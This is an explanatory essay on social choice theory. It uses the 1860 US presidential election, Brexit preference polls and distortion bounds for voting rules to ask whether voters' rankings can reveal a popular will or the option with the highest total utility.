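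Tabarrok and Spector wrote to 100 historians of the period and received 13 complete sets of estimates. On average, these historians estimated that 47% of Lincoln's voters would have ranked Bell second and 53% Douglas. The averages don't show how much the 13 disagreed, and the survey form left out rankings that Tabarrok and Spector considered implausible, such as Lincoln first and Breckinridge second.

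The percentages in the next table follow from the two profiles that Tabarrok and Spector print, once an evident misprint in one ranking is corrected. (They describe the margins in Riker's cycle as below 1%, but the printed profile implies margins of between three and nine points.)

| Contest or rule | Riker | Mackie | Historians' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln against Douglas | Douglas, 54 to 46 | Douglas | Douglas, 58 to 42 |
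| Bell against Douglas | Bell, 52 to 48 | Douglas | Douglas, 58 to 42 |
| Lincoln against Bell | Lincoln, 54 to 46 | Lincoln | Bell, 52 to 48 |
| Plurality | Lincoln | Lincoln | Lincoln |
| Borda count | Douglas | Douglas | Douglas |
| Two votes each | Bell | Douglas | Douglas |
| One vote against a candidate | Douglas | Douglas | Douglas |

Riker's cycle is fragile because it depends on his guess that 76% of Lincoln's voters ranked Bell second. If that share falls to just under 72%, with the difference going to Douglas and the rest of the profile unchanged, Douglas beats Bell as well as Lincoln and there is no cycle. Below about 67%, Douglas also wins when everyone has two votes.

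Douglas's lead over Lincoln is more certain. To beat Douglas in a two-way national vote, Lincoln would have needed about a third of Bell's and Breckinridge's supporters to prefer him, and all three reconstructions put the figure lower. Some doubt remains about Breckinridge's supporters, because some southern radicals hoped for a Lincoln victory as a step towards secession. If Douglas would have won a two-way vote, the national electorate under plurality rule broke the consistency condition that Puerto Rico's votes may have broken. It put Lincoln first out of four candidates but would have chosen Douglas if the two had run alone.

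Lincoln would probably have lost a national two-way vote, but under the electoral college he would still have won if voters had used ranked ballots within each state. The Faculty Lounge's *Would Lincoln Still Have Won in 1860 with Condorcet Voting?* (2017) points out that he had outright majorities in fifteen states, which he would have kept under any rule that respects a majority's first choice. At most he would have lost California, New Jersey and Oregon, leaving him with at least 166 electoral votes, still enough to win. Whether votes are added up by state or nationally is as much a part of the voting rule as how voters mark their ballots.

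### Whether disagreement between rules rules out a popular will

In *Can Populism Be Defended?*, Dowding (2006) separates two claims in Riker's book. One is that reasonable voting rules produce different winners from the same voter preferences, so none of the winners represents the popular will. The other is that nobody can tell from a result whether someone manipulated it, so results cannot be interpreted.

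Disagreement among voting rules does not by itself show that voters have no collective preference. If three witnesses name three different culprits, one of them may still be right. Riker needs a further premise, that no rule has a better claim than the others to express what voters want. He drew it from Arrow's theorem and similar results, which show that every method violates some reasonable standard. *Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2014) quotes his view that the social choice is sometimes "as much an artifact of morally imperfect methods" as of what people want. But some rules can be more imperfect than others. In two of the three reconstructions of 1860, the only rule in the table that fails to choose Douglas is plurality, which ignores everything below a voter's first choice. This is a good reason to distrust plurality when there are four serious candidates, but it does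 little to show that the voters had no collective preference between Lincoln and Douglas.

The inference also does not apply where the rules agree. Tabarrok and Spector note that Bill Clinton, who won the presidency in 1992 with less than half of the vote, would have won under any rule that gives points for places in voters' rankings. Mackie argues in *Is Democracy Impossible?* that such agreement is normal. Real voters' rankings, unlike those in examples invented to make the rules disagree, are at least mildly correlated, and with such rankings the reasonable rules tend to select the same winner.

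Dowding adapts one of Mackie's examples into a harder case for Riker's critics. Five people from a business school and four from a theology school must choose one of six drinks for a reception. The business school ranks beer first and coffee second. The theologians are teetotal, so they rank coffee first and beer last. Beer is the Condorcet winner, by five votes to four. Coffee wins the Borda count by 40 points to 25, because that rule takes account of how low the theologians placed beer. Mackie thinks the Borda result is plainly better, and that this shows what is wrong with Arrow's independence condition.

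Suppose wine, gin, whisky and vodka are added to the list. The business school places all four between beer and coffee, and the theologians place all four below beer. Beer now wins the Borda count by 61 points to 56, although nobody has changed their mind about beer or coffee and the theologians still cannot drink the winner. The Borda count depends on how many drinks are listed between beer and coffee, so it does not measure how much the theologians mind beer, as it had seemed to. Dowding concludes that sympathy for the theologians comes from a moral view about people who will not drink alcohol, and that no rule based on rankings can express this view.

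A weaker form of Riker's claim still holds. When two rules use the full rankings but pick different winners, choosing between them requires something other than the rankings, such as a view about whether a large majority's mild preference should outweigh a minority's strong one. The winner then reflects both the voters' rankings and that view. The problem was less fundamental in 1860, because the main difference was between a rule that used second choices and one that ignored them.

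### How often majorities cycle

A cycle would give Riker a stronger argument, because every possible winner would then lose to some rival by majority vote. He believed that cycles were nearly universal and usually went unnoticed for lack of data. Mackie reviewed the cases that Riker and his followers had published and argued that each rested on historical error or very weak evidence. *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* (Mackie 2009) describes cycles among mass voters as absent or trivial, and those in legislatures as unproven.

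Independent counts mostly support Mackie's view of elections. Regenwetter and Grofman (1998), in *Approval voting, Borda winners, and Condorcet winners*, studied three-candidate elections, most of them in professional bodies such as the Mathematical Association of America, where members could vote for any number of candidates. Their method estimates the rankings that could lie behind such ballots, and seven of their ten elections met its conditions. Six of the seven yielded a transitive majority ordering, and only one produced any cycles among the estimated possibilities. Three candidates allow only one kind of cycle, so the result may not hold for larger fields. Kurrild-Klitgaard reports a wider survey by Adrian Van Deemen, who found cycles in 9% to 10% of 265 collective choices. Van Deemen considered that rate too high to ignore, but it is far below Riker's estimate.

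National elections can also produce cycles. In Romania's presidential election of 2009, Traian Băsescu won the run-off against Mircea Geoană with 50.33% of the vote. Warren Smith's analysis of campaign polls, which Kurrild-Klitgaard also reports, suggests that Crin Antonescu, who was eliminated in the first round, would have beaten Băsescu but lost to Geoană. Smith put the probability of at least one cycle above 99%. That figure accounts for sampling error in the polls, but not for the chance that people would have voted differently in a real two-way contest.

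Sean Ingham, a political theorist, gives another reason to think Mackie has overstated his case. An election offers a few candidates, whereas a legislature setting a budget has practically unlimited options, and, as with guns and butter, almost every one of them may lose to another. In *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, Ingham (2013) adds that when people like compromises, even a budget that happens to be a Condorcet winner can stop being one after an arbitrarily small change in their preferences. Mackie had cited laboratory committees that reached stable decisions in such settings. Ingham replies that the researchers deliberately gave participants preferences with no Condorcet winner to see what they would do, so a majority may still have preferred something else when a committee stopped voting.

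Mackie offers a partial answer based on the uncovered set. An option belongs to this set if no rival both beats it and beats everything it beats. When policies vary along two dimensions and most voters are near the centre, the set shrinks towards a central point as the number of voters grows, so any cycles are among options that differ very little. Majority opinion in a large electorate might then identify a small region of acceptable policies, even if it identifies no single best one. Mackie concedes that this fails for pure disputes over who gets what, where the uncovered set is about as large as the range of voters' favourite options.

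How often cycles occur depends heavily on the set of options. A majority ranking usually exists for three or four candidates. But a government with a composite objective would have to consider all feasible budgets, and for those a majority ranking with a clear best option is unusual.

### Whether manipulation makes results meaningless

Riker's other claim starts from the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a sound result showing that voters can sometimes gain by casting false ballots under any reasonable rule. He added agenda control, the power to decide which options come to a vote and in what order. At Dowding's reception, an organiser who wants alcohol served can add the four extra drinks to the list, and the Borda count then selects beer. The theologians can respond by pretending to like beer least of all ten drinks, so that coffee wins again by 56 points to 45. Someone who saw only the final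 ballots would not know which rankings were sincere.

Riker thought that politicians could also manipulate voters by raising a new issue that splits an existing majority, and 1860 was his grandest example. In his account, as Mackie summarises it in *Unmanipulating the manipulation*, Democratic leaders kept slavery off the national agenda from 1820, and northern Whigs then looked for an issue that would divide the Democrats. Riker credited Lincoln with a manoeuvre in the 1858 Illinois Senate race that made Douglas appear anti-slavery and so lost him the South. Schofield (2003) objects that this does not explain why slavery became the most important question between 1858 and 1860. The account also fits poorly with the conclusion Riker wanted, because if party leaders had been suppressing an issue that voters cared about, the election that finally raised it may have revealed more about those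 voters than the quieter elections before it.

Riker inferred from the possibility of hidden manipulation that we can never know what voting results mean. Mackie calls this a fallacy, and Dowding agrees that Riker sometimes reasons this way. A shopkeeper who cannot tell whether a particular banknote is forged still knows roughly how much money is in the till if forgeries are rare. Riker's conclusion follows only if manipulation is common as well as hidden. Mackie devotes eight of his eighteen chapters to arguing that it is not common, and finds no case in which agenda control demonstrably succeeded.

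Charles Plott and Michael Levine steered their flying club's decision about which aircraft to buy by arranging the agenda. According to Dowding, Mackie set the episode aside because he found it distasteful, which does not refute it. Dowding thinks the episode shows how much successful manipulation depends on one side knowing more than the other. Agenda control can also happen openly. During the impeachment of President Clinton, Kurrild-Klitgaard writes, House leaders refused to allow a vote on an alternative that they knew would pass. The vote totals do not show this refusal.

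Mackie also found a contradiction in Riker's position. An agenda setter needs a good idea of what voters want, and so does a historian who says that manipulation took place. If preferences were unknowable, Riker could not have drawn up his profile for 1860 or found a cycle in it. A defender could reply that the knowledge comes from letters, speeches and polls rather than vote totals. That reply is fair, but it leaves only the modest claim that a result on its own does not show what voters prefer, and that other evidence can help.

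Dowding judges that Mackie wins on the history, which he calls the finest part of the book, but is less convincing on the theory. He points out that the will of the people, as Riker understood it, would have to come from citizens' rankings of every possible state of society. Elections avoid most paradoxes only because few people stand, and those few have the party backing or money to do so. Voters in 1860 could not choose William Seward, the favourite for the Republican nomination before the convention, so we cannot tell from their ballots how he would have done. This is a strong argument against treating a result as a society's verdict on all its options, but it does not affect the narrower claim that a majority preferred Douglas to Lincoln.

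### Votes as evidence about a right answer

The philosopher Jules Coleman and the political scientist John Ferejohn answered Riker differently in *Democracy and Social Choice* (1986). They suggested that a populist can treat votes as fallible evidence of what serves the common good, which may have a correct answer that does not depend on the voting rule. On this view, when two rules pick different winners, the question is which rule is more reliable, as it is when two medical tests disagree. The disagreement is no reason to think that there is no correct answer.

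Condorcet worked out the mathematics in the eighteenth century. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each voter independently has a 55% chance of being right. The majority in a group of 101 such voters is right about 84% of the time, and in a group of 1,001 it is right more than 99% of the time. If each voter has only a 45% chance of being right, the majority in a large group is almost certainly wrong.

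Both assumptions look doubtful for 1860. Opinion followed region and economic interest, so voters' errors were far from independent. Enslaved people, who had the most at stake, had no vote. Most readers today would also say that the question of slavery had a right answer, and that Lincoln's opposition to its spread was closer to that answer than Douglas's policy of letting white settlers in each territory decide. If so, the rules that made better use of voters' rankings would have produced the worse answer.

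Mackie argues that Coleman and Ferejohn's proposal would not defeat Riker even if it were correct. If a clever chairman could obtain any result by reordering the agenda, the result would be evidence of little except the chairman's wishes, whether or not a right answer existed. Coleman and Ferejohn therefore still need Mackie's finding that such control is rare. Their proposal also changes what a vote is supposed to reveal, because voters who judge what is best for everyone are giving an opinion that may be false, not stating what they want. Dowding notes that Riker began with a definition of this kind, in which citizens vote on the common interest, and then criticized votes that express preferences.

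### What authority a result keeps

Riker still saw a use for elections. "The function of voting is to control officials, and no more," he wrote. On this view, which he called liberal, the winner does not have to represent anything. Voters need only be able to remove people who govern badly, and the fear of removal keeps officials reasonably honest.

Mackie replies in *Plebiscitarianism against democracy* that if results are as arbitrary as Riker says, Riker's system removes officials at random and deters nobody. Dowding defends Riker by distinguishing arbitrary from random. A result can fail to represent voters' sincere preferences and still be more likely to go against a bad official than a good one, which is enough to give officials an incentive to behave well. The defence works, but it undermines Riker's claim that results are uninterpretable. If bad officials lose more often, results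 carry some information about what voters think of them.

The election of 1860 is an awkward example even of this modest function. The sitting president, James Buchanan, was a Democrat and did not run again. The two Democratic candidates together won 47.6% of the popular vote, almost eight points more than Lincoln. The totals do not show whether the Democrats lost the presidency because voters had dismissed the party or because its leaders had split it.

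Ingham thinks Riker drew the wrong lesson about institutions. If, for every policy, some majority prefers another, a representative government has no clear instruction to follow, and anyone who argues that it should respond to majorities has to explain what that means. Citizens who decide policy themselves in an assembly or a referendum do not face this difficulty. Their decision can have authority because they made it together as equals, even if it does not express a will that existed beforehand.

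Lincoln's authority was similarly procedural. He was entitled to the office because he had won under rules known in advance, whether or not most voters would have preferred Douglas. Such authority requires the losers to accept the rules, but seven southern states declared secession before his inauguration. Mackie suggests that the South might have seceded even if Douglas had won, so a voting rule that better reflected voters' rankings might not have prevented secession.

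## Brexit: rankings that leave the best option undetermined

Voters' rankings are easier to establish for Brexit than for the election of 1860, because pollsters asked thousands of people to rank the possible outcomes. But even a complete set of rankings from late 2018 does not determine which of the two leading options had the higher aggregate utility.

### What "Leave" covered

On 23 June 2016, 51.9% of voters chose to leave the EU rather than remain. The ballot had no question about what should replace membership. Britain could have joined the European Economic Area (EEA), as Norway has, and stayed in the EU's single market while accepting most of its rules. It could have left the single market but kept a customs union, with no tariffs on trade with the EU and a common tariff on goods from elsewhere. Or it could have left with no deal and traded on the general terms of the World Trade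 Organization. A government could carry out only one of these policies, and a vote for Leave was compatible with any of them.

Grant, Rohr and colleagues (2018), in *What sort of Brexit do the British people want?*, surveyed many of the same people in 2017 and 2018 and offered them four packages, described by their features but not named. In 2018, 39% of the Leave voters who took part both times chose the package matching no deal, 34% chose EEA membership, 16% the customs union and 12% EU membership.

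The Leave majority was therefore a coalition, like the 54% of Puerto Ricans who voted against their island's current status in 2012, and its win does not show that any single form of Brexit would have beaten Remain. Grant and colleagues used answers from their survey to simulate new referendums. Remain beat both no deal and the customs union but lost to EEA membership. The simulation assumes that people would vote purely on how they value the features of each package, which the researchers call "a big assumption".

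### Three options and six orderings

By late November 2018, Theresa May's government had negotiated a withdrawal agreement. Parliament could accept it (Deal), let Britain leave without one (No Deal) or keep Britain in the EU (Remain). Between 27 November and 4 December, YouGov asked 20,910 people to rank these three options and used a statistical model to estimate opinion in each constituency. The national estimates leave out the 12% who said they didn't know.

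| First | Second | Third | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remain | Deal | No Deal | 37.5% |
| Remain | No Deal | Deal | 8.7% |
| Deal | Remain | No Deal | 5.9% |
| Deal | No Deal | Remain | 21.2% |
| No Deal | Deal | Remain | 22.8% |
| No Deal | Remain | Deal | 3.8% |

The shares add up to 99.9% because of rounding. Remain has the most first places, with 46.2% against 27.1% for Deal and 26.6% for No Deal, so it would win a plurality vote. Three orderings put Remain above Deal, and their shares total 37.5 + 8.7 + 3.8 = 50.0 out of 99.9. Remain therefore leads Deal by 50.1% to 49.9%, which YouGov called a statistical dead heat. Both options beat No Deal, Remain by 52 to 48 and Deal by 65 to 35. Deal clearly wins the Borda count, which gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. It gets 214 points per 100 voters, against 202 for Remain and 183 for No Deal.

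The voting method matters here too, as it did in 1860. Remain was the most popular first choice in 600 of Britain's 632 constituencies, but Deal would have beaten both other options in head-to-head votes in about 370 of them.

These rankings contain no majority cycle. Kaye (2019), in *Deal > Remain > No-deal > Deal*, inferred one from separate polls in which majorities seemed to prefer Deal to Remain, Remain to No Deal, and No Deal to Deal. The last preference is doubtful. Kaye notes that more people opposed the deal than supported it, but many opponents were Remainers who would have accepted it to avoid leaving without a deal. When YouGov asked the same people to rank all three options, nearly two-thirds put Deal above No Deal.

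### What a second choice is worth

Suppose that every voter's utility is 1 for the first choice, 0 for the last and s for the one in between, where s lies somewhere from 0 to 1. In every hundred voters, Remain is the first choice of 46.2 and the second choice of 9.7. Deal is first for 27.1 and second for 60.3, and No Deal is first for 26.6 and second for 29.9. Their total utilities are:

- Remain: 46.2 + 9.7s
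- Deal: 27.1 + 60.3s
- No Deal: 26.6 + 29.9s

Deal has a higher total than Remain when 50.6s is more than 19.1, which means when s is more than about 0.38.

| Value of s | Remain | Deal | No Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.2 | 27.1 | 26.6 |
| 0.25 | 48.6 | 42.2 | 34.1 |
| 0.5 | 51.1 | 57.3 | 41.6 |
| 1 | 55.9 | 87.4 | 56.5 |

Most of the effect comes from two groups. The 37.5% who rank Remain first and Deal second each lose 1 − s if Britain takes the deal instead of staying in. The 22.8% who rank No Deal first and Deal second each gain s. When s is high, the Remainers lose little from the deal and the No Deal supporters gain a lot. When s is low, each group sees the deal as nearly as bad as its last choice.

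The value of s cannot be inferred from a ranking, because a Remainer who could live with the deal and one who finds it intolerable both write Remain, Deal, No Deal. Voting rules that award points by rank still have to use some value for s. Plurality in effect sets it at 0, the Borda count at 0.5, and a rule under which everyone votes against one option at 1.

If s is the same for everyone, No Deal never has the highest total, because Deal has more first places and more second places. But people differ in how much they value their second choice. Suppose everyone who ranks No Deal second likes it almost as much as their first choice, while all other voters care only about their first choice. No Deal then totals nearly 56.5, against 46.2 for Remain and 27.1 for Deal. This pattern would be odd, since 8.7% of voters would have to be almost equally happy to stay in the EU or leave it with no agreement.

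A more ordinary difference between people can have the same effect. Suppose s is 0.2 for everyone, but the people who rank No Deal first care twice as much about the whole question, so their utilities are 2, 0.4 and 0. No Deal now has the highest total, with 59.2 against 48.9 for Remain and 43.7 for Deal, although all six rows of YouGov's table are unchanged. Any option that even one person ranks first can have the highest total if that person has enough at stake.

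### Attempts to measure strength of feeling

Some surveys did ask about intensity. Will Jennings, a political scientist at the University of Southampton, analysed ratings of four outcomes on a scale from very bad (−2) through acceptable compromise (0) to very good (+2). On this scale, a Remainer who gives Remain +2, Deal −1 and No Deal −2 has an s of 0.25. The average ratings were −0.61 for No Deal, −0.45 for May's deal, and −0.07 for both Remain and a soft Brexit that kept Britain in the single market and customs union. Remain's average rating was higher than Deal's, as it would be if s were low.

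Remain and soft Brexit tie on aggregate utility, but their ratings were distributed very differently. About 35% of people called Remain very bad and 31% called it very good, while only 7% thought it an acceptable compromise. For soft Brexit, 28% chose the middle rating, 26% called it good or very good, and 14% called it very bad. Someone who thinks it worse to make a third of the country very unhappy than to disappoint more people mildly would prefer soft Brexit, but that is a judgement about which composite objective to use, which no survey of preferences can settle.

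Another YouGov survey, which academic researchers described in the New Statesman, asked over 1,600 people to rank four outcomes and then say how much they preferred each one to the next. The researchers concluded that Remainers cared more about remaining than Leavers did about leaving. If so, adding up utilities would favour Remain more than counting heads does.

All these comparisons depend on the rating scale. A haulier who expects to lose the business and a commuter who dislikes longer airport queues may both tick "very bad", and the scale then gives them the same utility. Grant and colleagues instead estimated how much people valued each feature of a package, in pounds per household per week. They found that EEA membership had the highest average value, while the customs union and no deal were worth less than remaining. But £5 a week matters more to a poor household than to a rich one,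 and converting money into utility requires an assumption about how much more.

### A fourth option and sixteen packages

YouGov's three options left out soft Brexit. In *The crazy polling of Soft Brexit*, Pagel reports a survey from the end of March 2019 in which over 5,000 people ranked soft Brexit alongside the other three. In her survey, soft Brexit meant staying in a customs union, the single market or both.

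The same rankings produced different winners under different voting methods. Softer Brexit won its one-to-one contests, though it beat Remain only narrowly. Under the alternative vote, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes, softer Brexit went out first. May's deal went out next, and Remain narrowly beat No Deal in the last round. Pagel also tried Coombs' method, which removes the option with the most last places. Remain went out first, then No Deal, and softer Brexit easily beat May's deal.

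Pagel exaggerates when she writes that softer Brexit was no one's first preference. In her survey and a repeat in May, 13% or 14% of people ranked it first and just over half ranked it second, according to *In order of what you want to happen, how would you rank* (2019), a page in What UK Thinks' poll archive. YouGov asked the public about similar options again in June. The first three rows below come from What UK Thinks' *With 1 being your most preferred outcome and 4 your least preferred* (2019) and its companion pages. The last row is the remainder that brings each column's total to 100.

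| Option, June 2019 | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softer Brexit | 16% | 50% | 29% | 5% |
| Remain | 43% | 7% | 8% | 42% |
| May's deal | 13% | 32% | 48% | 7% |
| No Deal | 28% | 11% | 15% | 46% |

May's deal now had the fewest first preferences, so it would have been eliminated first under the alternative vote. Softer Brexit would almost certainly have been eliminated next, because it would have needed votes from nearly all of the deal's supporters to overtake No Deal.

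The earlier calculation also works with four options. If everyone's utilities are 1, a, b and 0, from most to least preferred option, softer Brexit has a higher total than Remain when 43a + 21b is more than 27. Softer Brexit wins easily if the utilities are evenly spaced, with a at two-thirds and b at one-third, but loses if a is 0.4 and b is 0.2. May's deal and No Deal cannot come first for any values of a and b that everyone shares, so the rankings narrow the choice to softer Brexit and Remain without determining which has the higher total.

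The way options are described may matter as much as the voting rule. About one person in seven made softer Brexit their first choice in Pagel's survey, but a year earlier, 43% of the people Grant and colleagues surveyed twice chose the unlabelled package resembling EEA membership. Opinion had probably hardened in between, and the EEA is only one form of soft Brexit, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that some people who rejected soft Brexit by name liked its terms.

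Hix, van der Linden and Pickup (2020), in *Majority of Brits want a soft Brexit compromise but Leave voters don't*, went further and split Brexit into four features: access to EU markets, EU regulatory standards, the movement of people, and payments into the EU budget for joint research and student exchanges. Each feature had two versions, which makes 16 possible packages. In a conjoint experiment between March and May 2020, they asked 5,593 UK residents to choose between randomly drawn pairs of these packages.

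The researchers thought the EU would never accept the two most popular packages, which were variations on "having our cake and eating it". They expected the EU to grant full market access only if Britain followed EU standards, and to impose tariffs and quotas if Britain set its own. Half of the 16 packages fit these terms. Of those, the public as a whole preferred full access with EU standards, free movement for highly skilled workers, and payments for research and exchanges. Remain voters chose this package 89% of the time they saw it. Leave voters preferred a much harder package, with tariffs, quotas and British standards. They chose it 61% of the time, while Remain voters chose it 25% of the time.

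A government needs an objective that ranks feasible options, so the popularity of the two impossible packages matters less than it seems. A package's win rate against randomly drawn rivals works like a Borda score, since both count the rivals that people rank below it. Removing the eight impossible packages could therefore change the order of the eight that remain, just as adding four drinks changed the Borda winner at Dowding's reception. A better experiment would have shown people only feasible packages.

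Win rates are also easy to misread. Hobolt and Leeper ran a larger conjoint study in 2017, with eight features, and found that Remain voters accepted 29% of the packages under which all EU citizens had to leave Britain. They warned that other features sometimes outweighed this one, so the figure did not mean that 29% of Remain voters wanted the policy.

### Distortion: how much a rule can lose

If rankings cannot identify the best option, they might still limit how much a society loses by choosing the wrong one. Computer scientists study this limit through distortion, which Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced in 2006 and which Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, survey. Let uᵢ(x) be voter i's utility for option x, which cannot be negative, and let W(x) be the sum of these utilities over all voters. A voting rule f receives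 only the profile P and selects f(P). Its distortion is

distortion(f) = sup [ maxₓ W(x) ÷ W(f(P)) ].

The "sup" is the highest value that the ratio reaches or approaches across all profiles and all utilities consistent with them. A rule with a distortion of 1 always selects the best option, while a rule with a distortion of 3 can select an option with as little as a third of the best possible total.

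The near tie between Remain and Deal fits the survey's opening example. Suppose these are the only two options, 100 voters split evenly, and the rule selects Remain. The Remain voters may be almost indifferent, with utilities of about ½ for each option, while the Deal voters have 1 for Deal and 0 for Remain. Total utility is then about 25 for Remain and 75 for Deal, a ratio of 3. Choosing Deal would be no safer, because the intensities could be reversed.

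This example uses the standard assumption that each voter's utilities add up to 1. Without an assumption like this, no rule has a finite distortion. If one voter's utilities are a million for x and 0 for y, another's are 0 for x and 1 for y, and the rule selects y, then the ratio of x's total utility to y's is a million, and it could be made as large as we like. Fixing each voter's total limits how much one person can count. It also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake overall, which is convenient when designing an election but doubtful in the case of Brexit.

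With that assumption, the distortion of plurality rule is at most m² when there are m options. The winner gets at least 1/m of the first-place votes. Each voter who ranks the winner first values it at 1/m or more, because a first choice is worth at least as much as the average option. So with n voters, the winner's total value is at least n/m², and no option's total can exceed n.

No rule that always selects the same winner from the same profile can do much better. Suppose there are 800 voters and ten options. Eight options are each the first choice of 100 voters, and the other two, X and Y, are each the second choice of 400. Suppose also that the rule elects one of the eight, and that the winner's supporters all rank Y second. They might value all ten options equally, at 1/10 each, which gives the winner a total of 10 if no one else values it. The 400 who rank X second might value it as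 highly as their first choice, at ½, which gives X at least 200. X's total is then at least 20 times the winner's. With 20 options, the same construction gives a ratio of about 90, so doubling the number of options makes the possible loss more than four times as large. The loss grows on the order of m², where m is the number of options.

If the rule elects X or Y instead, the result can be worse, since all 800 voters might care only about their first choices and the winner's total would be zero. The Borda count has unbounded distortion because it can elect a compromise that nobody ranks first, and voters may all value that compromise highly or not at all.

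Rules that pick the winner partly by chance have much lower distortion, if their expected aggregate utility replaces W(f(P)) in the formula. The best possible bound is of order √m, so it grows only tenfold when the number of options grows a hundredfold. For any rule that doesn't use chance, there is some electorate for which its choice is terrible, but a lottery can give some chance to every option that might be very valuable. In *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2024) found the first rule that reaches the bound. It uses methods for choosing representative committees, so that most voters rank highly at least one of the options with a good chance of winning. They explain that ignoring a large group's favourites is risky because that group may feel strongly while everyone else is indifferent. A government would probably be reluctant to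 settle EU membership by lottery, though.

### Milder assumptions

The bounds improve greatly if preferences reflect distances. In this version, each voter and option is a point in a space of political positions, and an option is worse for a voter the farther away it is. Distortion then divides the voters' total distance from the rule's choice by the lowest possible total. For a majority vote between x and y, it is never more than 3. Let d be the distance between the options and suppose that x wins. Each of x's supporters is at least d/2 from y, since otherwise they would be closer to y than to x. They make up at least half of the n voters, so the total distance to y is at least nd/4. Only y's supporters are farther from x than from y, each by at most d, so the total distance to x exceeds the total distance to y by at most nd/2. This is at most twice the total distance to y, so the total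 distance to x is at most three times the total distance to y.

The same limit of 3 is achievable with any number of options. *Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) traces how researchers reduced the figure from 5 to 4.236 and then to 3, which no deterministic rule can beat. For rules that use chance, the best limit lies between 2.1126 and 2.13713. The paper also considers options that arrive one at a time and cannot return once rejected, as in hiring. With three options, the best limit for deterministic rules then rises from 3 to √13, or about 3.6. When utilities add up to 1 and there are enough options relative to voters, the worst case grows with the size of the electorate, to roughly two-thirds of m times n.

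Measuring voters' losses by their distance from each option rules out the most extreme cases, because it makes losses comparable between people. But it requires two voters who hold the same position to lose equally from every option, however much politics matters to each of them, which is a strong assumption for Brexit. The options also fit badly on a single line from Remain through Deal to No Deal, because 12.5% of YouGov's respondents ranked Deal, the middle option, last. Adding dimensions can accommodate those rankings, but it doesn't show whether distance is a good measure of how much someone would lose.

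Other researchers also use utilities but judge voting rules by their average result. In *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation*, Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues (2023) argue that worst-case analysis is too conservative to help in choosing a rule. They assume that each voter's utility for each option is drawn at random from the same distribution. With two options, majority rule gives the highest expected total utility whatever the distribution. For more options, they use an earlier result by Craig Boutilier and others, that the best rule gives each place in a ranking points equal to the expected utility of an option in that place.

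For Brexit, the distribution therefore determines s. Suppose that a person has probability p of finding each outcome acceptable, and that acceptable outcomes have a utility of 1 and others 0. With three options, the expected utility of a second choice exceeds that of a last choice by 3p²(1 − p), and the expected utility of a first choice exceeds that of a last choice by 3p(1 − p). Dividing the first difference by the second gives s = p. Deal is then the better bet if people find more than about 38% of outcomes acceptable, and Remain is better if they find fewer, but p is unknown, just as s was before averaging.

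Gonczarowski and colleagues propose binomial voting for cases where the distribution of utilities is unknown. With three options, it gives seven, four and one points. These are evenly spaced, like the Borda count's, so the rule would select Deal. If utilities range from 0 to 1 and their median is ½, it guarantees at least a quarter of the best achievable expected total. However, the guarantee assumes that utilities are drawn independently, and Brexit opinions were related. Someone who liked May's deal was far more likely to tolerate no deal than staying in, as the 21.2% and 5.9% in YouGov's table show.

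Distortion can also be high on average. In *Beyond the worst case*, Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023) construct electorates in which almost every utility is 0 and, on average, a single voter values a single option at 1. The rankings carry almost no information about who that voter is, so every rule has an average distortion of order m, the number of options, and choosing at random does about as well as any of them. By contrast, if utilities are spread evenly between two non-negative numbers, even choosing at random has an average distortion of at most 2. When all utilities are 0 or 1, asking each voter for the value of one option keeps the average distortion below a fixed limit, however many options there are. This suggests that a little information about how strongly voters feel can help more than a better way of counting rankings.

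### From bounds to a real electorate

A worst-case bound guarantees how a rule performs across every possible electorate. It does not measure how often the rule does badly, and the utilities that produce the worst case may not resemble anyone's opinions. When we know the profile, we can replace the general bound with the worst case for those rankings. For December 2018, suppose first that everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1 but s can differ from person to person. If Britain stays in the EU, the largest possible loss arises when everyone who ranks Deal second values it at 1 and everyone who ranks Remain second values it at 0. Deal then totals 87.4 and Remain 46.2, a ratio of 1.9. Similar calculations give the rest of the table.

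| Option chosen | Worst ratio if utilities run from 0 to 1 | Worst ratio if utilities add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Remain | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Deal | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| No Deal | 3.3 | 6.5 |

Remain was the most cautious choice under either assumption, because it had the most first places. But if s is the same for everyone, Deal is better over most of the range from 0 to 1. Someone who wants to limit the worst possible loss would therefore choose Remain, while someone who thinks s is probably about a half would choose Deal, and neither would be misreading the rankings.

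The table also shows how much the worst ratios depend on the scale used for utilities. Deal's worst ratio triples when utilities have to add up to 1 instead of running from 0 to 1, even though no one's ranking changes. Ratios also need a meaningful zero. Adding 10 to every utility doesn't change the differences between options, but it pulls every ratio towards 1. Jennings's average ratings were all negative, so their ratios would be meaningless, although their differences make sense.

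Tests on real data are more encouraging than the bounds. Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris (2023), in *Revisiting the Distortion of Distributed Voting*, study elections in which each district picks an option and a second rule chooses among the districts' picks. In theory, this increases distortion. With k equal districts and m options, the best bound for deterministic rules based on rankings is of order km². But when they tested such rules on Jester, a dataset of joke ratings, simple deterministic rules did well, and the Borda count did best even though its distortion is unbounded.

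Those data contain the ratings themselves, so the researchers could calculate how much aggregate utility each rule lost. Their results are good evidence that the worst cases are uncommon when opinions resemble tastes in jokes. EU membership may be a harder case. Two-thirds of the people in Jennings's survey gave Remain either the lowest or the highest possible rating, in almost equal numbers.

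## California 1990 and Alberta 2026: many questions decided one by one

The Brexit referendum combined decisions about trade, migration and budget payments in a single question. In other referendums, voters decide each issue separately. Their answers seem to give a government more information about what they want, although the winning answers take effect together and a different majority may have chosen each one.

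Suppose three people in a town vote on whether to build a clinic, a school and a road.

| Voter | Clinic | School | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | yes | yes | no |
| Eli | yes | no | yes |
| Fay | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Each project wins two to one, so the town builds all three, although nobody voted for all three. This is the multiple-election paradox. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker show that a majority cycle is a special case in which each question is a contest between two options.

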